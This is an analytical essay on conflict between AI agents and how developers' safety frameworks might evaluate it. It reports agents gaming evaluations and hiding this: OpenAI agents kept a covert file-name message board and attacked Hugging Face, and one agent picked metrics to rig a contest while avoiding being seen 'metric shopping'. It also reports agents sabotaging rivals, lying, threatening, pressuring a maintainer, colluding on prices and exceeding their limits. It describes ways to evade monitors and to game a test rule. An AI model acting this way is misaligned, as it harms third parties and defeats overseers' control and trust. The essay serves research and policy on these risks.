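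### Why customers may want a hard bargainer

The 64% figure needs qualifying because three-quarters of the prevented conflicts (48 of the 64) involve another developer's agent, and the peaceful agent may have prevented them by giving in.

Suppose two agents are dividing $100. Two peaceful agents take $50 each. When a peaceful agent meets a hard bargainer, the peaceful agent accepts $20 and the hard bargainer takes $80. Two hard bargainers fail to agree, and each loses $20 in wasted time and legal fees.

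If every agent is a hard bargainer, every customer loses $20 per meeting. If the developer with 40% of agents makes them peaceful, its customers earn an average of $32:

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32

Other developers' customers earn $20:

0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20 = 20

Other agents exploit the peaceful ones, yet the peaceful agents' owners still come out ahead, because they avoid so many expensive fights.

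Customers gain from switching to a hard bargainer once peaceful agents are common enough. If everyone else's agent is peaceful, a customer who switches gets $80 instead of $50. With these figures, a hard bargainer earns more than a peaceful agent whenever fewer than about 43% of the other agents are hard bargainers. Peaceful agents could therefore keep a large part of the market, but never all of it.

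That result depends on fights being expensive. If two hard bargainers eventually reached a deal that left each with $30, a hard bargainer would always earn more than a peaceful agent, and customers who considered only their own earnings would always choose a hard bargainer.

Customers may also expect an agent to take their side. Kolt explains that under the common law of agency, a human agent may not support the opposing party in a transaction or help the client's competitors. Kolt thinks applying this duty of loyalty to AI agents is far from straightforward, but customers could reasonably resent an agent that gave away their money to avoid conflict. An agent can still be loyal without being aggressive, just as a good lawyer often advises a client to settle because fighting the case would cost more.

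An agent is easiest to exploit when it concedes no matter what its partner does, especially if the partner can tell which model it is facing. It can avoid much of this by making fair offers and refusing unfair ones. Some evidence suggests that models can do both. Affonso found that how much models demanded when bargaining with other models did not vary with how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In a separate bargaining game, however, Anthropic's relatively cooperative models asked for 32% to 41% of the total, while OpenAI's newest models asked for more.

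Developers may find it hard to train agents that people can't exploit but that also avoid unnecessary conflict. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) calls for both and says that researchers are far from knowing how to achieve them together. For instance, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model lied and threatened rivals in a simulated business.

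### Safeguards against misuse leak too

A developer can't stop all misuse by protecting its own model either. Suppose attackers plan 100 attacks and use the 40% developer's model for 40 of them. The developer blocks all 40, but the attackers carry out 30 of these with an equally capable model that has no safeguards. The developer has prevented only 10% of attacks, less than the 16% of conflicts it could prevent in the worse case above. Its safeguards would prevent more attacks if its model were much more capable than the alternatives.

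Attackers can also combine models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes an experiment by other researchers in which an attacker gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a well-protected model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker, more permissive one. Investigators would then have two developers to question, as they would after a conflict between agents.

Developers adopted safeguards against misuse even though these leaks made prevention incomplete and their own liability was unsettled. By the time the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described it as still unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, developers had been testing for weapons risks for almost three years. Neither incomplete prevention nor unclear liability can therefore fully explain why they left conflict out of their safety frameworks.

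But when an attacker switches to another model, the original developer is no longer involved. In the example, attacks using its model fall from 40 to zero, even though most of the attacks still happen. A developer that makes its agents peaceful gets much less protection if one aggressor is enough to start a conflict. Its agents were involved in 64 of every 100 conflicts, and 48 of those still happen. So a company worried about headlines and lawsuits would benefit more from blocking misuse, even where the two precautions prevent similar amounts of harm. This is probably the strongest part of the attribution argument.

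### Copies of the same model

The argument is much weaker when all the agents come from one developer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that lawsuits over such incidents would most likely depend on negligence, so the victim would have to show that the lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. That may still be hard to prove, but the victim doesn't have to divide the blame between two labs.

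The same was true of a misuse case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. Anderson uses the case to show that safeguards on each copy can miss what the group is doing. But Anthropic was the only model developer involved and could change the safeguards itself.

The incentive problem also disappears when agents meet only copies of themselves. The developer then supplies all the agents, so making them peaceful prevents every conflict, whether it takes one aggressor or two to start one. No outside agent can exploit them, and no competitor benefits without contributing. These conflicts may also deserve attention because they could be large, since Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong, others are likely to go wrong too.

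Conflict evaluations should therefore start with agents that a developer runs on its own systems, such as copies sharing a codebase or a limited supply of computing power. The developer writes the instructions, keeps the records and controls the environment where the agents interact, so it can find the cause of a failure and fix it.

Customers' agents built on the same model should come next. Kolt gives the example of a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent when one company developed and operates both. That company can test and retrain both agents, but the customers write some of the instructions and have opposing interests. If the company makes the model more willing to compromise, it should check that neither buyers nor sellers consistently end up worse off.

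Conflicts between different developers' agents are the hardest place to start, because the evaluation needs access to both models and each company may wait for the other to act. Testing each model against copies of itself can't replace that evaluation. When DeepSeek's sellers competed only with each other in Lee's experiment, they captured only 24% of the extra profit a cartel would make, which gave little warning of how much they would earn by following Gemini's prices.

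## Conflict between agents in developers' own tests and incidents

Anthropic has set copies of its own model against each other, which is the easiest kind of conflict evaluation for a developer to run. The copies sabotaged one another's work. Anthropic published this as research, a day before it released a Risk Report under its safety policy. Findings about conflict now reach developers mostly as research, as incidents they have to explain, or as evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it works against what its developer or users want. Evidence about models' tendencies has also entered the documents that accompany safety frameworks mainly as evidence about misalignment.

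### From ability to tendency

Google DeepMind's framework addresses misalignment mainly by assessing what a model is able to do. The level it tracks for stealth and situational awareness covers skills a model would need to deceive the people overseeing it. If a model lacks those skills, Google can argue that it is unable to deceive them, without measuring how often it would try.

Anthropic relies more on its models' tendencies. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, based mostly on evidence from that summer. Anthropic redacted some text from the public version, but gave the full version to METR and its own Stress-Testing Team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

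Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a similar purpose. It argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no such goals, and that the model could not have undermined that assessment. The first two claims are about what the model tends to do. They need the third, an inability argument, because a model that could fake good behaviour would pass the assessment whatever its goals were.

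In its first full Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic explains why evidence of models' propensities, not just their abilities, becomes more important as they improve. Catastrophic sabotage is very unlikely while models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review what they produce. Once models do large amounts of technical work with little oversight, the likelihood depends on whether they have dangerous goals and how closely people monitor them.

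Anthropic has since updated its rating of this risk several times, including in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the release report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two versions of one model:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report, mainly about Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
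| June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Risk Report on events up to 15 July | Low |

In the April update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they made Mythos Preview significantly more dangerous, but said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The Next Web reported that the August rating was the first to be "low" rather than "very low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's own argument supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. No single finding about conflict appears to have caused the change.

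### What counts as sabotage

In February, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using powerful access within an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophe. The company prioritises very large effects, such as making a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. It lists eight pathways, most of which involve AI research or a model escaping control. For example, a model could do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code or poison the training data of later models.

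Two of the eight pathways extend beyond Anthropic, one to other AI developers and the other to major governments. An agent that manipulated a government's decisions could fall under the government pathway. But if two governments' agents followed their instructions and escalated a border crisis, neither would have sabotaged the government it served.

These assessments do include behaviour that a cooperation researcher would recognise. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more willing than earlier models "to manipulate or deceive other participants" when told to pursue one narrow objective. Measuring how a model treats others in a shared setting is close to a conflict evaluation, but Anthropic used the result to judge whether the model might have dangerous goals, and still considered the risk low.

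The August report's threat model may make conflict between agents less likely to fall within its scope. February's definition covered damage that a model caused inadvertently, but thezvi writes that by August the threat model focused on intentional harm and excluded honest mistakes. He objects that most of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer was incidental harm. Many conflicts between agents also cause incidental harm, because agents can ruin a shared resource while each is only trying to finish its own task.

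He also doubts that ruling out eight pathways is much evidence about the rest, because Anthropic has prepared for those eight in particular. This criticism is fair, and the list could miss conflict between loyal agents, for example. He is sceptical about detection as well. Anthropic's models had hacked three real websites during evaluations, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

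### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on 13 August 2026, describes the test in which copies of a model sabotaged each other. The researchers asked three copies on a shared machine to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers based this set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use. They ran the test 120 times per model and let each group work for up to four hours.

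All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out of the machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own programs so that rivals would leave them alone. The researchers had given them goals that could not all be met, but nobody had told them to attack anyone.

The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

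- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree to stop or to settle the matter some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict is still going on when the time runs out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

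The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, a Mythos model first won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a live system, customers could lose service or data before the agents reached a truce. A developer would learn more by also recording whether any agent used force and how much damage that caused.

Two or three of the 120 runs ended without a truce, so the true rate of such failures could plausibly be as high as 7%. This estimate applies only to this task, and the rate could be very different with more agents or higher stakes.

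Truces also varied in quality. In many, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which is probably what their users would have wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

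If three customers had owned those agents, two of the customers would have lost out in a contest they had not approved. A test that counted every truce as a success would score this ending the same as one in which the agents stopped and asked.

### Do more capable models cooperate better?

The researchers conclude that prosocial behaviour (acting with regard for others) varies independently of a model's other capabilities. They note that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. A more capable agent can use force faster, so capability alone won't make it restrained.

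But Anthropic's results as a whole are more mixed:

| Task | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve a clash of instructions | Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs | Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or did not settle |
| Choose well when one of four sources lies | Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lying increased | Sonnet models fell to about 62% |
| Use a fact that only one group member knows | Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time | Other models' groups managed 17% to 36% |
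| Build a game in a shared codebase | Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and combined most of their work | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of their work but mostly kept to their own files |

In the second task, an agent could catch the liar by noticing that its reports contradicted the honest ones. In the third, the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong choice, so an agent had to realise that its private information mattered and persuade the others. Both tasks take skill, and newer or more capable models did better at them. Mythos 5 also had the best record of truces, so the test of conflicting instructions supports only the claim that a capable model can still do harm before reaching a good outcome, which is weaker than the claim the researchers make.

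The game project is better evidence for their claim. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. The 80-agent groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but added few to the finished version because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line of models than Mythos, was the only model whose agents both shared files and combined most of their work. All the games were bad, including Sonnet 5's, despite its better teamwork.

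Training probably explains part of these differences. Claude's lies and threats occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing simulated businesses. Anthropic attributed them to training Claude on business tasks and against hostile agents. Anderson recounts that Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8 and the behaviour disappeared. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a developer can make an agent much less aggressive without making it less capable in general.

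### Copies that make the same mistake

Agents can also do damage without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests as often as 30 times a second. Each agent had a reason to send more requests because the others were doing the same. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

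The researchers think that failures like this spread easily because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When 30 copies started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other still all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced everyone's reward.

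An agent that sends too many requests is a nuisance on its own but can bring down a system when a thousand copies do the same at once. The researchers expect more variety outside the laboratory, where agents come from different developers and have different instructions and histories. They suggest giving agents a forum to agree on rules, though this would work only if the agents were inclined to collaborate.

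Communication had a worse effect in the researchers' pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. In theory, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

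Even without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The researchers call this collusion too, but matching prices alone doesn't prove it, because sellers in a fiercely competitive market would also charge the same price, just above what they paid. The researchers don't report how far the matched prices were above 10, so this result is weaker than the one with the private channel. Lee's experiments, which compared profits with those of a cartel, are better evidence that models can keep prices high without talking.

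### Hugging Face

The agents in the conflict over the Python program needed to cooperate more, whereas the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was dangerous because agents cooperated when they should not have. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant them to work separately. Some that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in the names of files on an internal system they had broken into. OpenAI's researchers described this on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

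Anderson writes that the agents began to call themselves a "swarm" and used attack methods that other agents had shared. One reasoned that it should keep attacking Hugging Face because its peers were. At one point OpenAI cleared the message board without having noticed that it existed, and the agents eventually set it up again. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

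Anderson says the agents were trying to get the answers to their evaluation, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. In either case, they attacked another company's systems because of a test they had been given.

It is less clear how much the group changed its members. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have needed little persuading. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. This reflects badly on the group, but it is less surprising if only agents inclined to cheat found the board.

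These agents would have scored highly on many cooperation tests because they shared useful information, built on each other's work and kept their arrangement going after an interruption. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, o3 withheld information even though sharing it carried no penalty.

Cooperation can make agents more effective at hacking, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic asked 45 copies of Mythos Preview, coordinating through a shared forum, to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while copies working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. About half of the 266 were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of computing. Anderson suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks,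 where agents can combine several weaknesses and act before defenders respond.

OpenAI believes the Hugging Face attack was partly caused by training agents to assist a coordinating agent, which made them more willing to defer to others. Anthropic's training against hostile agents seems to have had the opposite effect, making Claude threaten its rivals. A developer that trained its agents to yield sooner in conflicts like the one over the Python program could therefore make them easier to recruit into an attack, so it would need to test for both problems after such training.

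### The UK institute's test

On 4 August 2026, a day before OpenAI's talk, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident with Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

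In one case, the model pressured the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. Anderson reports that copies of the model in separate runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. He considers this less serious than the coordination at OpenAI.

Anthropic's own evaluations had also led to incidents, but Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude that never tried to work with other agents. In some cases, the model tried to stop the task. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked. A conflict evaluation would probably have missed this behavior because no rival agent was involved.

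### What changed afterwards

These incidents changed how organisations test and train models. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. OpenAI paused some of its training, began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and gave outside evaluators a role in checking training. Those changes mainly address agents that escape their limits or subvert their developers' intentions. They could prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but would do little to stop two customers' agents from ruining a shared resource while staying within their permissions.

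Outside organisations have classified the incidents in a similar way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares them with a list of warning signs for loss of control, and classifies one of Anthropic's incidents as an AI system acquiring resources without authorisation. This reasonably describes an agent breaking into a system. It also places the incident under a risk that the EU Code already requires developers to assess, so a developer can respond without adding conflict between agents to its framework.

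Release reports have become an important source of such cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably has more to do with how much it discloses than with how its models compare with others. METR left out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, so a staged conflict between agents would probably not qualify.

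Few system cards report tests of how agents behave towards one another. Anderson found only Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. He overlooked the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has a section on multi-agent work. But Anthropic put that section in the chapter on capabilities, alongside coding and web search. The tests there had teams of agents do search and programming tasks, so they give little evidence of how the agents would treat a rival.

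The same card's alignment chapter comes closer, with a test of "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals". Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions, and analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it was aware of doing something wrong. The agents that locked each other out to finish a conversion job behaved in much the same way.

The August Risk Report's definitions also suggest how Anthropic could classify that conflict. According to thezvi, the report calls a model's processing misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Disguising a program to get past a colleague's defences probably qualifies. But the report counts misalignment as severe only if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Sabotaging a rival's conversion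 job probably would not, unless the job was something like safety research at an AI company.

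## What advocates of conflict evaluations could do

Anthropic's researchers have watched copies of its model sabotage one another, but the company has published no rule for how to respond to such a result. Advocates of conflict evaluations could help developers write such a rule, and could start in at least six ways. Several of these need only a short document or a new test scenario, so advocates can pursue more than one at a time.

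### Write one narrow threat model

"Conflict between agents" covers many different paths to harm, so advocates should choose one and describe it in detail.

Extortion is a good candidate. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to collect overdue debts and lets it write to debtors unsupervised. The agent finds that debtors pay sooner when it threatens to shut down their computer systems. It threatens 10,000 of them, carries out some of the threats and causes more than $1 billion in damage.

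California's law and OpenAI's definition of loss of control already include unsupervised extortion. Testers could also measure it by counting how often an AI agent makes threats that nobody authorised, and how many debtors it can threaten in a day compared with a person using ordinary software.

Advocates could send a two-page version to OpenAI while it rewrites its Preparedness Framework, and ask OpenAI to include conflict among the framework's research categories. They could also offer it to the Frontier Model Forum, whose briefs help developers describe risks in the same way. Its *Publications* page lists ten issue briefs from February 2025 to July 2026. Five of the titles are about biological or CBRN risks, and none is about conflict between agents.

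Critics could fairly say that advocates chose the case to fit the rules. The case also leaves out the border crisis and the shared lake, so a developer could adopt it and claim to have dealt with conflict. Advocates should accept that risk, because a developer that has assessed one kind of conflict will find it harder to argue that the whole subject lies outside its framework.

### Test what agents could do if pushed

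Coerciveness and deception, both on Tilli's list for the Cooperative AI Foundation, are partly abilities. A developer could therefore test models for them the way it tests for weapons knowledge, and perhaps make an inability argument.

Copies of a model can already coordinate when nobody is checking for it, as OpenAI's agents did through file names during the Hugging Face attack. So a developer can't argue that its models are unable to collude, but it might be able to argue that a monitor would notice if they did.

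To test whether copies of a model can collude secretly, a developer could give one copy a number from 1 to 64 and ask it to hide the number in an ordinary progress report. A second copy would read the report and name the number, while a monitoring model looked for hidden messages. The second copy would be right 1.6% of the time by guessing. If pairs stay near that rate even after testers train them for the task, the developer has some evidence that they can't collude secretly in this way. If they succeed half the time and the monitor misses it, the developer needs a safety argument that doesn't rely on the copies being unable to collude.

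*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises a Gradient Institute study and suggests a useful companion test of agents' tendencies. Testers tell the agents that nobody is monitoring them and see whether they behave differently.

These inability arguments may not hold for long, because models will probably get better at hiding messages. Developers would also have to train models to collude covertly for the test, and keep those models secure. But OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards already covers collusion between a model and its overseers, so advocates could offer OpenAI a finished version of the test without asking it to recognise a new risk.

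### Add conflict scenarios to alignment assessments

Developers and their outside evaluators already check whether models deceive or sabotage the people they work for. Adding several agents with conflicting instructions to some of those scenarios would cost much less than setting up a separate programme.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators are a good opportunity for advocates. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps and possible improvements, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on what they are assessing, evaluators can get unfinished models, training data and monitoring records. Advocates could therefore send Transluce a working conflict scenario now, with the code and a scoring guide.

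Tests of single agents can miss what happens in groups. Anderson cites research showing that agents can resist correction as a group even when each accepts it individually. He also thinks developers need to know how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one a group gives it. A tester could measure this by giving an agent a harmless job and having other agents try to recruit it into cheating.

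The main weakness is that two loyal agents could still pass an alignment assessment while ruining a shared resource. To catch this, testers would need to record the damage to everyone involved as well as how well each agent obeyed.

### Use the conflict item in the EU Code

The EU Code already lists conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk, but signatories can conclude that it creates no such risk. Advocates could try to make it harder for signatories to conclude this without evidence.

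Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which signed the Code, and wrote *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* as a fellow at Mila. She argues that common protocols for connecting agents, such as Google's Agent2Agent, make it less and less plausible for a provider to call interactions between different companies' agents unforeseeable.

A provider can't test its model with every system it might interact with, so Nugteren wants providers to consider how the model behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that have other objectives. She also wants the European Commission to require interaction tests when a model's use alongside other systems is foreseeable, including tests with several providers' models in one sandbox.

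One of Nugteren's examples is weaker than she suggests. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* reports that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. She attributes this solely to the interaction between the models. But the paper studies attackers who combine models on purpose, so the result strongly supports testing models together but is poor evidence that they will come into conflict.

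The easiest of her proposals to adopt is a disclosure rule requiring providers to say in their documentation where they had not tested a model with other agents. Advocates could ask the AI Office to request the same statement in the reports that signatories already send it. This wouldn't oblige anyone to run a test, and a reluctant company could repeat the same sentence for every model, but it would give regulators and customers something specific to ask about.

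### Start with copies of one model

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources distinguishes three situations. In the simplest, which it calls "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. In the others, either several organisations share rules or agents meet in the open with no central authority. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier Gradient Institute study, covers only singular governance. It offers methods such as red-teaming, but leaves each organisation to decide how to evaluate and treat the risks.

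Most clashes between copies of a model inside one company will be only a nuisance, but they can be serious at a developer whose agents do much of its research and share its main code repository. Anderson warns that some feature of such a shared environment could make many copies misbehave at once. This could damage safety work, monitoring code and the training of later models at the same time, which would make the conflict similar to the sabotage that developers already assess.

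A developer could start by replaying a real clash from its own records, much as Anthropic based its test on behaviour it had seen in use. But good results would not show that the model cooperates with other developers' agents.

### Pair each test with a safeguard

A developer is more likely to adopt a test if it can do something about a bad result. Advocates could therefore propose each test together with a protection and a way to check that the protection works:

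| Failure in the test | Safeguard | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lock each other out | Remove their power to change one another's accounts | Repeat the test and look for other forms of sabotage |
| Agents flood a shared system | Limit requests and the number of agents running at once | Count how many useful jobs get through |
| A mistake spreads through the group | Use fixed formats for messages and keep earlier versions to return to | Plant a false fact and time the recovery |
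| Agents join others in breaking rules | Separate their contexts and use a monitor from another developer's model family | Plant a message that invites them to cheat |
| Agents have incompatible instructions | Make them stop and ask a person | Check whether people notice a harmful proposal |

The third row is based on a failure in an experiment described by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. An agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The rest of the group concluded that the list had existed and tried to recover it, even after people repeatedly told them it never existed.

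Developers already have some of these safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's service for managed agents limits how far agents can delegate work and how many can run in one session. Limiting the number of agents can greatly reduce the opportunities for conflict, since going from 80 agents to 10 cuts the number of possible pairs from 3,160 (80 × 79 ÷ 2) to 45.

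They also describe an IBM proposal for responding in stages, first slowing an agent's use of tools, then isolating resources, and finally shutting the agent down. A developer could use the early stages after a minor clash, when a shutdown would be excessive.

Each safeguard has a drawback. Agents with separate contexts can't learn as much from each other, and people who see too many requests for approval start approving them without reading. Casper and Mindermann note that Perplexity and Anthropic have identified this approval fatigue as a weakness. A sensible first project would be to measure conflict and useful work with and without one existing limit, such as the cap on concurrent agents.

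### A specimen rule

The rule below applies to copies of a model that a developer wants to use together inside the company. "Force" means disabling, deleting, disguising or locking out work without a person's approval. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has established what rate of conflict is safe.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Setting | Ten copies share a codebase, with 60% of the computing power their jobs need. In a quarter of runs, two copies also have incompatible instructions. All have the permissions they would have at work. |
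| Partners | Copies of the same model. In a third of runs, a scripted agent that takes more than its share replaces one copy. |
| Measure | The share of runs in which any copy uses force, even if it later makes peace. Testers also record how many users' jobs the agents finish or abandon. |
| Trigger | Force in two or more of 600 runs. |
| Response | The copies may not share write access until the developer removes their power over one another's accounts, limits groups to five and adds a monitor from another model family. |
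| Retest | 600 new runs with the safeguards on, and again after any major change to the model or its permissions. An outside evaluator chooses the scenarios and publishes every result. |

The trigger corresponds to a limit of about 1%. If force occurs in one of 600 runs, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate in these conditions is below 1%, but they can't if it occurs in two. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 88% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 20%.

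Testers count runs because it is often hard to identify the agent at fault. Nugteren cites *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, in which the best AI methods picked the responsible agent only 53.5% of the time. The rule doesn't require testers to identify that agent, since the same developer is responsible for every copy.

Current models would probably trigger the response, so it restricts shared access and doesn't block the model's release. The sabotage in Anthropic's study suggests that they would trigger it, although every run of that test involved incompatible goals. But if every model fails, a developer might as well apply the safeguards from the start and use the test to decide when it can relax them.

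### Where a developer could game the rule

Repeated testing is the simplest way to get around the trigger. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes a single test only one time in five, but a developer that can test it five times and keep the best result has about a 67% chance of at least one pass. An outside evaluator should therefore publish failed attempts and require the developer to explain what changed between attempts.

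The developer could also make the setting easier, for example by giving agents 95% of the computing power they need instead of 60%, which would leave them much less to fight over. It could design scenarios around tasks its model handles well, or train the model on scenarios so similar to the test that passing would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

The definition of force leaves gaps too. An agent might delay a rival by requesting endless reviews of the rival's code, which isn't on the list of what counts as force. All ten copies might also pass by giving up as soon as they meet resistance. Testers would catch this if they recorded abandoned jobs, but they would need to look for new delaying tactics.

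Training against the test could make such tactics more common. Anderson argues that adding another model to detect bad behaviour won't solve the problem if that behaviour still earns high rewards, because agents then have a reason to hide it. Testers should take their evidence from the computer's own records, because agents in Anthropic's study disguised their programs. They should also check whether training has made the copies too willing to follow one another.

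### The case for platforms and standards

Developers' frameworks may be the wrong place for most conflict evaluations. They cover one company's models, while conflict often depends on the whole system, including which agents interact, what they can see and who enforces their agreements. Nugteren gives the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, though no individual program malfunctioned. Testing each program separately would have given little protection.

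A platform can set conditions for every agent that uses it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries follow shared rules. Companies that want their agents to trade together could agree on tests, message standards and a way to settle disputes. They could also share monitoring data, so that the platform's operator can see when several agents raise prices together and halt trading.

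The platform doesn't need to change the agents' goals. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points out that the designer of an open market can't assume that every participant has trained or instructed its agent to be considerate. In CoopEval, contracts and mediation gave even selfish models a reason to cooperate. Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", which would describe what such a mechanism requires, how well it has worked in tests and what safety failures testers saw. A marketplace could publish one without waiting for any developer to revise its safety framework.

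Some of the developers' own researchers have reached similar conclusions. Anthropic says that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from stronger intelligence or from aligning each agent separately, and calls for better training environments and new social systems designed for AI agents. Casper and Mindermann write that some failures across groups of agents will need interventions that no single party can carry out.

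Advocates have also asked for much more than tests by developers. In earlier advice, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommended sandbox tests with several interacting agents, training to reduce coercion and collusion, and IDs for agents. After the incidents of summer 2026, the foundation published a memo based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* gives five areas for action:

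- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models.
- Evaluate: build tests and sandboxes for conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically.
- Report: share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

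None of the five actions is a threshold in a developer's framework, though a threshold could support the second. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) announced a follow-up seminar on 10 September about which organisations should carry out each action. Its speakers included people who work on European standards and independent auditing. Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* draws ideas from maritime law, because ships from many countries also need common rules and ways to resolve conflicts.

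The case for platforms is strong where somebody runs one. It is much weaker on the open internet, where a single malicious agent can pose as many customers and vouch for itself, so even a reputation system may mislead. A platform that earns a commission on sales might also have little interest in stopping its sellers from keeping prices high. Standards bodies have their own priorities. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agents in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. These would help to trace a conflict, but not necessarily to prevent one.

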